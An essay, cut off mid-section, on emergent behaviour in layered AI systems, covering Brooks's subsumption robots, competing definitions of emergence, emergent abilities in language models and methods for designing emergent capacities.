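# Designing for and explaining emergent behaviour in layered AI systems

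## Layered AI systems and the capacities their parts produce

A layered AI system is made of groups of components, some of which work on top of others, and it can often do things that none of those components does alone. A clear early example is the subsumption architecture, a way of controlling robots that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced in 1986. In such a robot, many simple behaviours run at the same time. A higher layer can replace the signals going into a lower layer or block the signals coming out of it. Otherwise, the lower layer runs as it did before the higher one was added.

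*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) builds each layer from small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few named states and moves between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Modules send each other messages over fixed "wires". They share no memory, nothing synchronises them, and no central module directs them. A new message overwrites any earlier one that the receiving module has not yet read, so messages quite often get lost.

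The links between layers are extra wires. A wire that ends at a module's output inhibits that output, so a signal on the wire blocks anything the module sends for a set period. A wire that ends at a module's input suppresses that input, so the new signal replaces the usual one for a set period and the module treats it as if it came from the usual source. In the 1986 version, the designer had to fix a long period in advance. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which the period lasts two ticks of a clock, with a tick of about 0.04 seconds on most of his robots. In that version, a higher layer keeps control only while it keeps sending signals. If it stops for a tenth of a second, the lower layer regains control of the motors.

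The order of construction matters too. Brooks listed eight "levels of competence", from avoiding contact with objects (level 0) up to reasoning about how objects behave and changing plans accordingly (level 7). Each level informally describes what the robot should do, and a control layer is the machinery that makes the robot do it. The designer builds the layer for level 0, debugs it and never alters it, then adds the layer for level 1 on top, and so on up the list. When the 1986 paper appeared, levels 0 and 1 worked, level 2 worked in part, and the other five were still plans.

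### What Allen does with one, two and three layers

The robot in that paper was Allen, the first that Brooks's group built this way. It was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with a ring of twelve sonar range sensors and two cameras. Most of the computing ran on a separate machine, which communicated with the robot by radio.

With only the avoidance layer running, Allen keeps away from things. One module turns the sonar readings into a map of the obstacles around the robot. Another treats every detected point as a source of repulsion that falls off with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. Leaving out a constant, the total is

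F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the distance to point i and uᵢ is a vector of length one that points towards it. When F is large enough, the Runaway module commands a move in that direction. Separately, the Collide module halts the robot if something is dead ahead. The result is that Allen finds a large empty space and stays there until something approaches, and then it moves off. Two people working together could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives. Brooks wrote no herding module. Being easy to herd is just what repulsion amounts to when the obstacles are two people with a destination in mind.

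With the wandering layer added, Allen no longer stays in one place. Every ten seconds or so, a module generates a random heading. The Avoid module adds this heading to the total force that the avoidance layer has already computed and sends the result towards the motors, suppressing Runaway's command. Collide still works as before. Allen now roams the room without hitting anything, though it tends to overshoot slightly into places where Runaway reacts.

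The exploration layer gives Allen a destination. Brooks meant to find corridors of free space with the cameras, but the vision module was unfinished, so he used a sonar routine instead. After the robot has been idle for a few seconds, the Whenlook module inhibits the wandering and starts a search, which usually selects the most distant point in the room. A path-planning module then sends Avoid headings towards that point instead of random ones. These headings don't account for nearby obstacles, so Avoid adjusts them as it did the random ones. Because the robot then doesn't follow the planned headings exactly, the exploration layer has to measure its actual movement from the wheels and send corrections. Allen detours around people who walk in front of it but still reaches the goal, even if it has to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles.

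Sonar errors sometimes place the goal behind a wall. Allen then drives towards the wall until the attraction of the goal and the repulsion of the wall nearly cancel. Avoid discards any motion that would take less than a second, so it issues no command and the robot stops. The lack of movement triggers Whenlook, which starts a new search, and Allen sets off for somewhere else. The robot therefore abandons unreachable goals, although no module is designed to recognise them. Researchers call behaviour like this emergent, meaning roughly that it arises from the interaction of the components with each other and their surroundings and that nobody wrote it into any one of them.

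The evidence for all this is modest. The physical robot had spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. Brooks reports no collisions in that time, but adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

### The older chain

Brooks was reacting against a design that *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) calls the sense-model-plan-act framework. Its best-known example is Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey's camera sent pictures to a computer, which combined what it found in them into a description of the world in symbolic logic. A planning program searched that description for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and the robot carried them out. Brooks's *New Approaches to Robotics* reports that each cycle could take robots of this kind between one and five minutes, or longer. The rooms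 also had to suit the robot. They were bare and carefully lit, with dark baseboards to mark where the wall met the floor and blocks whose faces were painted different colours.

Allen and Shakey could each do something the other could not. Allen coped with people walking about, while Shakey could push a block to a place that a person had named on a teletype. Twenty years later, Brooks himself conceded that no mobile robot working in a less prepared environment had matched everything Shakey did.

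The older robot, Shakey, also had layers. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes five, from the bottom up: the vehicle with its radio and computer links, elementary commands such as "roll" and "tilt", packaged skills such as "go to" and "push", the planner, and an executive program that ran and monitored the plan. Without the planner and executive, Shakey does nothing because its skills receive no commands, whereas Allen without its exploration layer is still a complete robot that wanders.

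In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) traces the characteristic weakness of each design to stored information. A robot that plans from a model can make mistakes when the world changes and the model is not updated. Gat describes researchers chasing such robots to hit the emergency stop after a wrong turn. A robot that stores almost nothing avoids this problem, but it can't remember a wall its sensors detected a moment earlier. If the wall then reflects the sonar beam away at an angle, the robot acts as if the wall were not there.

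Brooks himself draws the contrast that matters most for explaining what a system can do. In the older design, engineers write modules for perceiving, modelling and planning, and expect behaviour such as avoiding an obstacle to emerge from their combination. In his robots, engineers write modules for behaviours such as avoiding obstacles or standing up, and anything that could be called planning has to emerge from those. He admits that this symmetry is a little too neat, since few of the older systems had a real connection to the world and their behaviour was often more hoped for than observed. Still, both designs involve capacities that nobody wrote down, because the way a designer divides up the system determines which capacities have their own component and which have to arise from several.

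### Three things that "layer" can mean

In robotics, a layer is a control layer, meaning a group of behaviours, or of programs that choose between behaviours, with some authority over the layers below. A component is a module, such as Runaway or Avoid, or a whole behaviour made of several modules. Later robots also had layers, but with different contents. By 1998, according to Gat, the standard arrangement was a fast feedback controller at the bottom, a sequencer in the middle that selects which behaviour should run, and a slow planner on top. Gat also notes that "behaviour" can mean a piece of code or what the robot physically does when the code runs, and he capitalises the word when he means the code.

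A neural network has layers in another sense altogether, and Brooks took the trouble to say in a footnote that his work had nothing to do with neural networks. A network layer is a set of simple units, often called neurons, that perform one step of a calculation. In the plainest kind of network, layer l takes the list of numbers h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ from the layer before and computes

h⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b)

where W and b are adjustable numbers and f is a fixed function that is not a straight line. Training changes W and b, usually in all the layers together, until the output of the last layer scores well on examples. The obvious component is the single neuron, though researchers also study larger groups of neurons as units. What sets these components apart from Allen's is their history. Brooks gave each module a job and tested each control layer before he added the next. Nobody gives a neuron a job. If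 it turns out to have one, somebody has to discover that afterwards.

The newest sense concerns the software around a language model, a large neural network that by itself only continues text. Engineers wrap the model in programs that pass it a task, read its output, run any searches or code the output calls for, feed the results back in, and save notes for later. Here a component is the model as a whole, a tool, a memory store, or an agent, which is a model together with its instructions and tools. Several agents may exchange messages. Suppose such a system writes a program, runs it, receives an error message and corrects the mistake. Debugging by trial requires both writing and running code. Neither the model nor the tool that runs the code can do both, so the capacity belongs to the loop that connects them.

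These senses nest. The model that counts as one component in a software layer contains many network layers, each with thousands of neurons, and engineers could put the entire assembly in charge of a robot with control layers. *From Modularity to Emergence* (Chen and Crilly, 2016), a guide to complex systems by two design researchers at Cambridge, defines a component as whatever a given description does not divide any further. The definition makes no claim about how the physical object itself divides, so it does not single out any of these components as the real one. The same object has different components for someone who assembles agents and for someone who studies neurons. This seems right, and it means that an explanation of how a capacity arises from "the parts" is incomplete until it specifies which parts.

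### Understanding a capacity and engineering it

Should people who build layered systems try to understand how a capacity arises from the parts, or should they engineer for the capacity directly? Suppose a designer wants Allen to abandon unreachable goals more quickly. The designer could work out how the balance of attraction and repulsion, the one-second threshold in Avoid and the idle time that triggers Whenlook lead the robot to abandon a goal, and use that explanation to decide what to adjust. Or the designer could engineer for the result directly, for instance by adding a module that measures progress towards the goal and cancels the goal when progress stops, or by letting a training procedure tune the whole system until it abandons such goals sooner. The direct approach doesn't require the designer to find out why the original robot behaved as it did.

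If understanding and building always went together, little would hang on the answer. They come apart in both directions.

People can build systems whose behaviour they cannot explain. Brooks designed the wiring of his robots and knew it completely, but he still sometimes found it hard to trace an action to one place in the system, because several behaviours were running at once or switching rapidly. Trained networks are much harder to explain. Engineers can read every number in W and b and have a full record of the training procedure, but they cannot yet tell from these how the network does what it does.

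People can also explain what they cannot build. Brooks recalls the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's observation that an ant's complicated track across a beach owes more to the beach than to the ant. This may explain the track perfectly well, but it doesn't help anyone build an ant, because it assumes a creature that can already walk and turn aside. Familiarity with a finished machine is an even weaker form of understanding. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review, retells Brooks's story about 1890s flight researchers who travel through time, ride in a 1980s aeroplane and go home to copy what they saw. They have seen an aeroplane work but lack the basic knowledge to build one.

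Even a complete explanation in terms of the right parts only goes from parts to behaviour. Given Allen's modules and a floor plan, one can work out that the robot will stall in front of a wall and then leave. It is usually harder to start from a wanted behaviour and find modules that would produce it, since many combinations might work and most will not. Brooks thought that careful design of simple behaviours and their interactions could often produce useful results, but he did not guarantee in advance that it would.

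## When a behaviour counts as emergent

Anyone who studies Allen's wiring can predict that the robot will abandon a goal behind a wall, although Brooks wrote no module for this. Some researchers call the behaviour emergent because no module was written for it, while others say it is not emergent because it can be predicted. If emergent behaviour is unpredictable by definition, nobody can design for it, and Stepney, Polack and Turner (2006) complain in *Engineering Emergence* that some authors give up on design for this reason. If emergence instead depends on how the parts and the whole are best described, engineers can aim for it.

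### Four definitions

The philosopher David Chalmers (1990), in *Thoughts on emergence*, a message to an internet newsgroup, starts by setting aside two extreme definitions of emergence. The first covers only properties of the whole that nobody could deduce from the parts, even with the most sophisticated reasoning. Apart from the difficult case of consciousness, he sees no evidence that such properties exist. The second covers any property that the whole has and none of its parts has. This definition is so broad that filing cabinets and decks of cards qualify.

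He combines two definitions that fall in between. In the core cases, simple mechanisms combined in simple ways produce complex, interesting behaviour. More generally, somebody designs a system according to certain principles, and interesting properties arise that were not among the designer's goals.

The requirement of simple combination excludes programs written in COBOL, a business programming language. The circuits that run such a program may be simple, but its behaviour is complex because the programmer imposed a complicated structure on them. The clause about goals includes an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, because its design, though complicated, does not contain the number 35 anywhere.

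Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated and robotic creatures, had a more practical need. They kept reporting emergence and had no agreed way to check the reports. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, offered a test with three conditions, all of which must hold:

- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between components in a language L1.
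- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design fully describes the global behaviour of the running system in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Simulated wasps pass the test for emergence. Each wasp uses a lookup table to place bricks according to the bricks it detects nearby, and together the wasps build structures strikingly like real nests. A wall-following robot with one behaviour for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls fails the test. Its builder, Luc Steels, called the wall-following emergent because neither behaviour senses or uses equal distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues accept that the language used to describe the wall-following differs from the language used to describe the two behaviours,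 but say that anyone who knows both behaviours can readily deduce the result. By that reasoning, Allen's tendency to abandon goals would probably fail too.

A third approach treats the difficulty as a fact about the system, independent of the observer. Mark Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, begins with nominal emergence, where a whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. Being a circle is such a property, since points have no shape. But if you know that all the points are equally far from a centre, you can derive the circle at once, so he calls this property "resultant". In strong emergence, at the other extreme, the whole has causal powers that the powers of its parts cannot explain. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in current science. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, traces much of the confusion about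 the word "emergence" to its use for both the strong and weak kinds.

Weak emergence falls between nominal and strong emergence. A nominally emergent property is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from all the facts about the parts, but only by simulation. These facts are the rules the parts follow, each part's state and position, and anything random or external that affects them. Simulating means stepping through the interactions one moment at a time, without using a formula to skip ahead.

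Bedau's main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if exactly two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads and throws off debris. According to Bedau, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run the game, and the growth stops after 1,103 steps. If the rule were instead that every cell becomes alive, anyone could predict the result without running the game.

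Stepney, Polack and Turner keep the two languages of the artificial-life test but drop its requirement of surprise. They describe emergence by three characteristics. First, matter, energy or information flows constantly through the system, so its behaviour depends on its surroundings as well as its parts. Second, lower-level processes settle into stable patterns, which count as single things at the higher level and change more slowly. Third, the language H, which describes the whole, uses different concepts from L, which describes the local parts. They treat emergence as a matter of degree that grows with the distance between L and H, and suggest that measures from information theory might quantify it.

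### The same four cases

The table applies these definitions to the weight of a machine, a moving pattern in the Game of Life, a neural network that sorts its inputs into classes, and a payment between electronic purses. A dagger marks a verdict that the authors state explicitly. The other verdicts follow from the authors' definitions.

| | Chalmers | Ronald and colleagues | Bedau | Stepney and colleagues |
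|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a machine | No | No | No | No |
| Glider | Yes† | Yes, while the link to the rules is hard to see | Yes for where gliders appear, barely for how a lone one moves | Yes† |
| Neural classifier | Yes†, but not if classifying was the goal | Yes† | Open | Yes |
| Money transfer | No | No, for an observer who knows the proof | No | Yes, weakly† |

A machine's weight is easy to classify as not emergent because it is the sum of its parts' weights. The parts have weight too, the same language describes both, and the total surprises nobody. Chalmers's clause about goals fits this case a little less well. If the machine turns out too heavy for the floor, its weight is interesting and not one of the designer's goals, just like the limit of 35 users, so only the core definition excludes it.

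A glider is a pattern of five living cells in the Game of Life that reappears one cell further along the diagonal after four steps. For Stepney and colleagues, it clearly involves two languages, since L has only stationary cells that switch on and off, while H has things that move and collide. Bedau's definition is harder to apply. Someone has to simulate four steps to discover the repetition, but can then use it as a short cut to predict that a glider with nothing in its way will be 1,000 cells along after 4,000 steps. Simulation still seems unavoidable for finding out whether a random starting grid will produce gliders, and where. The clause about goals complicates the case further, because people have built working computers inside the game out of streams of gliders, and someone who places a glider on purpose gets exactly what they aimed for.

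Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the three conditions to neural networks of the kind that recognise handwritten characters. L1 covers the connections, the weights and the functions that the neurons compute. L2 covers input patterns and the classes the network assigns to them. The network meets the conditions because an observer who knows every weight still can't fully explain why it copes with handwriting that was not among its training examples, or predict its answer without doing the whole calculation. Chalmers also lists such networks among his examples, and they fit his core definition well, but his clause about goals would exclude them because recognising characters is what the designer wanted.

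His discussion of evolution shows that whether something meets that clause depends on the goal one assumes. Intelligence is emergent if one thinks of evolution as aiming to copy genes, but not if one thinks of it as aiming to produce intelligent organisms. Similarly, a language model's ability to translate is emergent if its developers only wanted it to predict text, but not if they wanted a useful assistant, even though the network is the same in both cases.

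By Bedau's definition, the classifier's behaviour is weakly emergent if no derivation of its answers is shorter than running it. This includes derivations nobody has found yet, so a shortcut discovered later would show that the behaviour was never weakly emergent. Whether the classifier meets the definition therefore remains an open question.

The money transfer produces the sharpest disagreement. In the Mondex system, each electronic purse raises or lowers its own balance when certain messages arrive. Stepney and colleagues call the transfer weakly emergent because it appears as one indivisible event, moving value between purses, only in the description of the group. Yet Stepney and two other colleagues had already proved the protocol correct by refinement, a mathematical procedure that connects an abstract specification to a concrete design. The proof covers every run without simulating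 any, so the transfer is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

The two-language account is broad enough to count a computer's memory as emergent from its logic gates and a running program as emergent from the flow of electrons, so the COBOL program counts as emergent again. The account's advantage is that it treats emergence and proof as compatible. Stepney and colleagues expect refinement to fail only when the two languages are too far apart, as they think happens with gliders. An engineer can therefore use the distance between the languages to judge whether refinement is likely to work, even when everyone agrees that the behaviour is emergent.

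### Surprise and its observer

If emergence is defined by surprise, whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on who observes it. Stepney and colleagues point out that a glider would then be emergent only the first time someone saw it, and not even then if a friend had already described it. Schraudolph (1990), replying to Chalmers on the newsgroup, raised a similar problem with the word "interesting".

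Damper's *Emergence and Levels of Abstraction* describes a regularity that stopped being surprising once it was explained. George Zipf found that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. This surprised Zipf so much that he took it as a sign of some intelligent principle of least effort. Benoit Mandelbrot then showed that text produced by hitting typewriter keys at random obeys the same law, and Li later proved this with elementary probability. Damper also cites a counterexample to the idea that emergence depends on surprise. It comes from the computer scientist John Holland, who says John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is still a great example of emergence even though people now know it in detail.

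Ronald and colleagues anticipated the objection. They admit that people are easily surprised, so they judge emergence by how long the surprise lasts, that is, how hard the observer has to work to get from L1 to L2. On this reading, a glider still counts as emergent on a second look, and would stop counting only if the observer understood how the rules produce its motion.

That is a better test, but Ronald and colleagues don't follow it when they judge flocking. In Craig Reynolds's 1987 simulation, each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, steer towards their average heading, and steer towards their average position. The flock parts around an obstacle and reunites behind it. Ronald and colleagues say this was a clear case of emergence when it first appeared, but suggest that it might no longer pass because the technique has become so common in computer graphics. Common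 use has made flocking familiar, but it hasn't shortened the path from the three rules to the flock's behaviour around an obstacle.

If the difficulty of that path is what matters, the natural measure is the length of the shortest derivation, which doesn't depend on how anybody feels. This is roughly Bedau's definition of weak emergence. A behaviour that meets it is emergent for every observer, even an imaginary one who calculates many orders of magnitude faster than any human. Surprise is easy to check, though it varies from person to person, whereas confirming weak emergence means showing that no short cut exists. That would be hard for a robot in a machine room, and for most real systems nobody can do it.

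Neither of them implies that a behaviour is erratic. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive. Every starting pattern soon collapses into, at most, a few small patterns that stay still or blink. People who have watched many runs can safely predict this, but they can find out which small patterns remain in a given run only by simulating it, so Bedau still counts the behaviour as weakly emergent. An engineer who has tested a system thoroughly may likewise be able to rely on a behaviour without being able to derive it.

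### A label in place of an explanation

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, objects to using "emergence" as an explanation by itself, however the word is defined. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as in the claim that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. Taken literally, he says, the usual definition of emergence covers everything above the level of a quark. He argues that people who learn that intelligence is emergent may well stop being curious about it, even though they can make no new predictions about any mind.

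Ronald and colleagues had made much the same complaint about their own field, artificial life. Researchers may record unexpected behaviour in a society of simulated agents as "emergent behaviour" and move on, whereas a programmer would debug a bank's accounting program that did something unexpected.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* counters that calling consciousness an emergent phenomenon conveys more than calling it a phenomenon. This is true, but the extra information is mostly about what the system lacks. Someone who calls Allen's abandoning of goals emergent is claiming that no module detects unreachable goals, and anyone could refute this by finding one. The claim is useful to an engineer, who then knows not to look for a single part to adjust, but it doesn't help predict how long Allen will wait at the wall. That requires knowing the forces and time limits that make the robot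 stall and then move on, and an engineer who knows those no longer needs the word "emergent".

Yudkowsky is right about explanation, but people can still use the word "emergent" to classify behaviour. A rough sense is enough for that. Allen's behaviour is emergent in the sense that it comes from interaction and nobody wrote it into any component. A designer may also need to ask whether anybody wanted the behaviour, whether it surprises them and whether a short derivation exists, but these are separate questions.

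### "Emergent abilities" in language models

Research on language models gave "emergent" another meaning. Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply, so the rise could not be predicted from tests of the small models. This definition compares systems of different sizes and doesn't mention components or interactions, whereas the older definitions compare two descriptions of one system. The main similarity is that both involve surprise, in this case for someone extrapolating from small models to large ones.

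In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps could come from the scoring. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰.

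| Accuracy per token | Expected number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy per token improves by about a quarter, while the score for whole answers rises more than eightfold. At a per-token accuracy of 0.50, a model would produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts, which would look like no ability on a test of a few hundred questions. A model family that improved steadily from 0.50 to 0.99 would therefore seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

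In practice, tokens aren't independent. If getting one right makes the others more likely to be right, the chance of a perfect answer is higher than p¹⁰, though never higher than p, and it rises less abruptly.

The arithmetic proves that the score can jump without a jump inside the model. It can't prove that nothing inside the model jumped on a particular task, since that depends on how accuracy per token changed. The ability is still real, because a ten-digit sum with nine correct digits is wrong, and people who use a model for addition need the whole answer to be right. But if accuracy per token rises smoothly, a developer who tracks it can anticipate the jump in the score. The ability is then still new but no longer surprising, much as with Zipf's law.

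Some researchers question whether the jumps on different tasks are separate events. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a paper whose title includes the question of whether emergent abilities are "just in-context learning", in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If they are, a model that got better at in-context learning could improve on many tests at once, and what look like many abilities would be a single one.

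Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, approach the dispute with a definition from the study of complex systems, where a property of the whole is emergent when a few higher-level variables can replace many details about the parts. Whether a curve is steep or smooth is not evidence for or against emergence in this sense. To show that addition is emergent, researchers would have to find something inside the network, perhaps a stable pattern of activity that represents the carried digit, and show that they can use it to predict the model's answers without accounting for every weight.

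## Three ways to produce a wanted capacity

Suppose a designer wants a wheeled robot to follow a wall at a distance of about half a metre. In direct construction, the designer gives this capacity its own component, a controller that measures the distance to the wall and corrects it. In design for emergence, the designer chooses simple components that produce wall-following when they run together, although none of them is designed to follow a wall. In search, the designer decides how to score wall-following and lets an evolutionary or training procedure try many controllers and keep those that score well, without specifying how they should work.

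Someone watching the finished robots may be unable to tell which of the three options produced each one. In *Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter, the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier warn against assuming that a rat or robot that follows a wall has an internal module for wall-following. Observers divide behaviour into segments that suit them, and nothing inside the animal or machine has to match those segments. The three options differ in what the designer has to know beforehand.

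### The same wall-follower, built three ways

The following numbers are illustrative. Each correction is a single change in the robot's distance from the wall, which is simpler than real steering.

For direct construction, let d be the current distance in metres and 0.45 the target. At each step the controller removes a fixed fraction k of the error:

new d = d − k (d − 0.45)

Each step therefore multiplies the error by (1 − k). With k = 0.5, a robot that starts at 0.62 m moves to 0.535 m, then to about 0.49 m, then to 0.47 m, continuing towards the target. With k = 2, each step overshoots the target by the size of the previous error, so the robot alternates between 0.62 m and 0.28 m forever. The designer has to know how to measure the distance and how strongly a turn of the wheels affects it. In return, if the robot starts to swing, the designer can easily tell which component to inspect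 and which number in it to reduce.

The version designed for emergence has no target distance. One rule turns the robot towards the wall when it is more than 0.50 m away, and another turns it away when it is less than 0.40 m away. A third component constantly drives it forward. Without the first rule, the robot would lose the wall at a corner that bends away from it. Without the second, it would hit the first bulge in the wall. Without the forward motion, it could stay still at an acceptable distance from the wall. Luc Steels's wall-following robot, which failed the surprise test of Ronald and colleagues, worked on the same general plan.

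Whether the combination works depends on the size of the corrections.

| Size of each correction | Starting distance | Distance after each correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.62 m | 0.57, 0.52, 0.47 | Stays at 0.47 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.52 m | 0.47 | Stays at 0.47 m |
| 0.15 m | 0.62 m | 0.47 | Stays at 0.47 m |
| 0.15 m | 0.52 m | 0.37, 0.52, 0.37, … | Swings for ever |

In the last row, both rules work exactly as written, but the band in which neither rule acts is only 0.10 m wide. A correction of 0.10 m or less can't jump across the band, so the robot settles from any starting distance. A correction of 0.15 m jumps across it from a third of all starting distances. The designer could test this robot from 0.62 m, see it settle in one move, and conclude that large corrections are an improvement.

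So the designer must know what each rule does and also how the size of the corrections compares with the width of the band, a comparison that is not part of either rule. With a real robot, the designer would also have to consider that a turn changes the robot's heading, so the distance keeps changing afterwards, and that a sensor error can start or stop the swing.

To use search, the designer might connect the distance sensors to the wheels through a small neural network and start with fifty random sets of weights. Each set drives the robot for a minute. The procedure keeps the best scorers, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. Researchers have evolved wall-following on real wheeled robots in roughly this way. The designer no longer needs to know a good value for k or a safe size of correction, but has to know what to score, what to vary and where to run the trials. If the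 score only counts time between 0.40 m and 0.50 m from the wall, a robot that parks at 0.45 m gets a perfect score, so the score has to include progress along the wall. If every wall in the trials is straight, the procedure doesn't select for the ability to handle corners.

The resulting network might contain something like the distance controller, two opposed tendencies like the two rules, or an arrangement that resembles neither, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

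### The inverse problem

Researchers at Harvard's Designing Emergence Laboratory pose two problems about systems with many interacting components. The forward problem is whether they can predict the collective outcome from the rules the components follow. The inverse problem is whether they can design low-level behaviours that guarantee a particular high-level result.

In the Game of Life, the inverse problem can be much larger than the forward one. Solving the forward problem means running the game with a given rule and starting pattern. For the inverse problem, suppose a designer wants a particular moving pattern and allows any rule that depends only on whether a cell is alive and how many of its eight neighbours are. Two states and nine possible counts make 18 cases. The rule can make the cell alive or dead in each case, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. A computer can try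 them all, but the designer also has to choose a starting pattern, and a ten-by-ten patch of cells has 2¹⁰⁰ of those, or about 10³⁰. No formula gives the right rule and starting pattern for the wanted result, and most combinations do nothing of interest.

Size is only part of the difficulty. In *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, Li, Ren and Lu (2026) describe the inverse problem as ill-posed in general, meaning that a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change abruptly when the target changes slightly. Even the wall-follower has all three problems. The distance controller and the two rules both solve the original problem, so the solution isn't unique. With corrections of 0.05 m, no choice of thresholds will make the two rules settle the robot within a band 0.02 m wide from every starting distance. With corrections of exactly 0.10 m, the robot always settles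 in a band 0.10 m wide but not in one a millimetre narrower.

Li and colleagues propose a common notation for both directions. In the forward problem, one knows the states X of the units, the rules R for their interactions, the disturbances W from outside, a function D that updates the units and a function π that summarises them, and works out the behaviour of the whole:

Y = π(D(X, R, W))

The inverse problem is to find the rules, the update, the summary and any outside control that would keep the system within a range of acceptable values of Y. This is still more a research programme than a method. Its hypotheses concern how tightly a designer should constrain such a system, and Li and colleagues say that their small pilot neither supports nor refutes any of them. In one of the pilot's two tasks, covering an area with 30 units, tightening the constraint hardly changed any of the measurements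 because the task was too easy. Their opening story, about a drone swarm that recovers within three seconds once its constraints are relaxed, is an illustration rather than a record of a real flight.

### Why stepwise refinement breaks down

Refinement, the method behind the proof for the Mondex electronic purses, matches the operations in a specification with those in a program. Suppose the specification describes a set of customers and an operation that adds a customer. The program instead has a sorted list and an operation that inserts a name at the right place. A "retrieve relation" links the list to the set by ignoring the list's order. The engineer proves that, under this relation, inserting a name has the effect specified for adding a customer. After similar proofs for the other operations and for the starting and final states, the engineer knows that any sequence of operations will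 meet the specification. If the specification and program differ too much for one proof, the engineer writes an intermediate description and proves the refinement in two smaller steps.

Polack and Stepney (2005), in *Emergent Properties Do Not Refine*, try to do the same for gliders. They specify a region that small repeating patterns can cross. When two patterns meet, a single pattern should continue in the direction of one of them. The obvious abstract operations are moving and colliding. The engineer then needs a cell operation that corresponds to moving, but none exists because a cell can only update its own state.

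Looking at the whole grid is of limited help. If we draw a box around a glider and follow it for four steps, the box moves one square, stays put, moves one square at right angles to the first move, and stays put again. The diagonal motion in the specification is the sum of these four steps, so no single step of the program carries it out. Polack and Stepney conclude that there is no simple relation between the specification and the program that a refinement proof could use.

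The starting state is also a problem. In ordinary refinement, engineers prefer to begin with empty sets and zeros and let the operations build up the rest, but an empty Life grid stays empty. The only way to guarantee a glider is to "rig" the start by drawing a known one with enough clear space around it. Neither the specification of the glider nor that of the cell shows what to draw, so someone must already have discovered a glider. The designer also needs a separate monitor that can recognise a glider over several steps, since no individual cell's state reveals it.

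*Emergent Properties Do Not Refine* is a position paper built around a single example, and its title is stronger than its argument. For the two-rule wall-follower, a short proof shows that the robot settles if its corrections are no longer than the width of the band. The proof works because the specification and the rules both concern distance from the wall, so little translation is needed. Polack and Stepney allow for such cases. They expect systems with negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers its own correction, to be easier to start, because they may reach the wanted behaviour from any starting state. They also expect this advantage to shrink as the wanted behaviour is specified more exactly. Any simulation of Reynolds's bird-like agents might flock, but only some starting states produce a flock of a given size, speed and direction.

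They write that ordinary refinement is, in practice, repeated guesswork guided by experience rather than a smooth progression from the abstract to the concrete. Textbook authors, they add, adjust the specification until the proof works out neatly. Emergent systems involve the same kind of guesswork, but with many more ways to guess wrong.

Stepney and colleagues propose replacing the search for one long chain of refinements with an architecture of three elements: a model of the whole, a model of the single component, and an integrated model that combines the components so that the wanted behaviour emerges. An "integration environment" links the three, because both the whole and the component can be restated in its terms. One of their examples is a population of tiny artificial platelets that would stop bleeding. The whole is a collection of platelets that move and clot, the component is a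 single platelet that responds to its sensors, and the integrated model is an array of such platelets forming clots. The integration environment is the blood vessel, where both clots and platelets have positions. Refinement may then work within each part, but someone still needs a creative idea to come up with the platelet's rules. Stepney and colleagues also warn that confidence in simulated platelets doesn't carry over to real ones in a real vessel, because in a simulation engineers have designed the environment as well as the components and can verify both.

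### Choosing components for how they interact

If designers can't derive the rules, they can start with interactions they already understand and adjust them. Polack and Stepney predict that catalogues of such interaction patterns will become the normal tool. An earlier design by Steels illustrates the process.

In *Cooperation Between Distributed Agents Through Self-Organisation*, Steels considers a vehicle that has landed on a distant planet, where a group of small robots must find samples of a valuable rock and bring them back. The samples lie in clusters in unknown places. He rejects giving each robot a logical description of the terrain, a planning program, and a way to discuss plans with the others. He thought this hopeless, partly because no existing program could extract such a description from sensor data, and partly because every robot would have to carry several megabytes of memory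 and something like a powerful workstation, which is no longer a serious obstacle.

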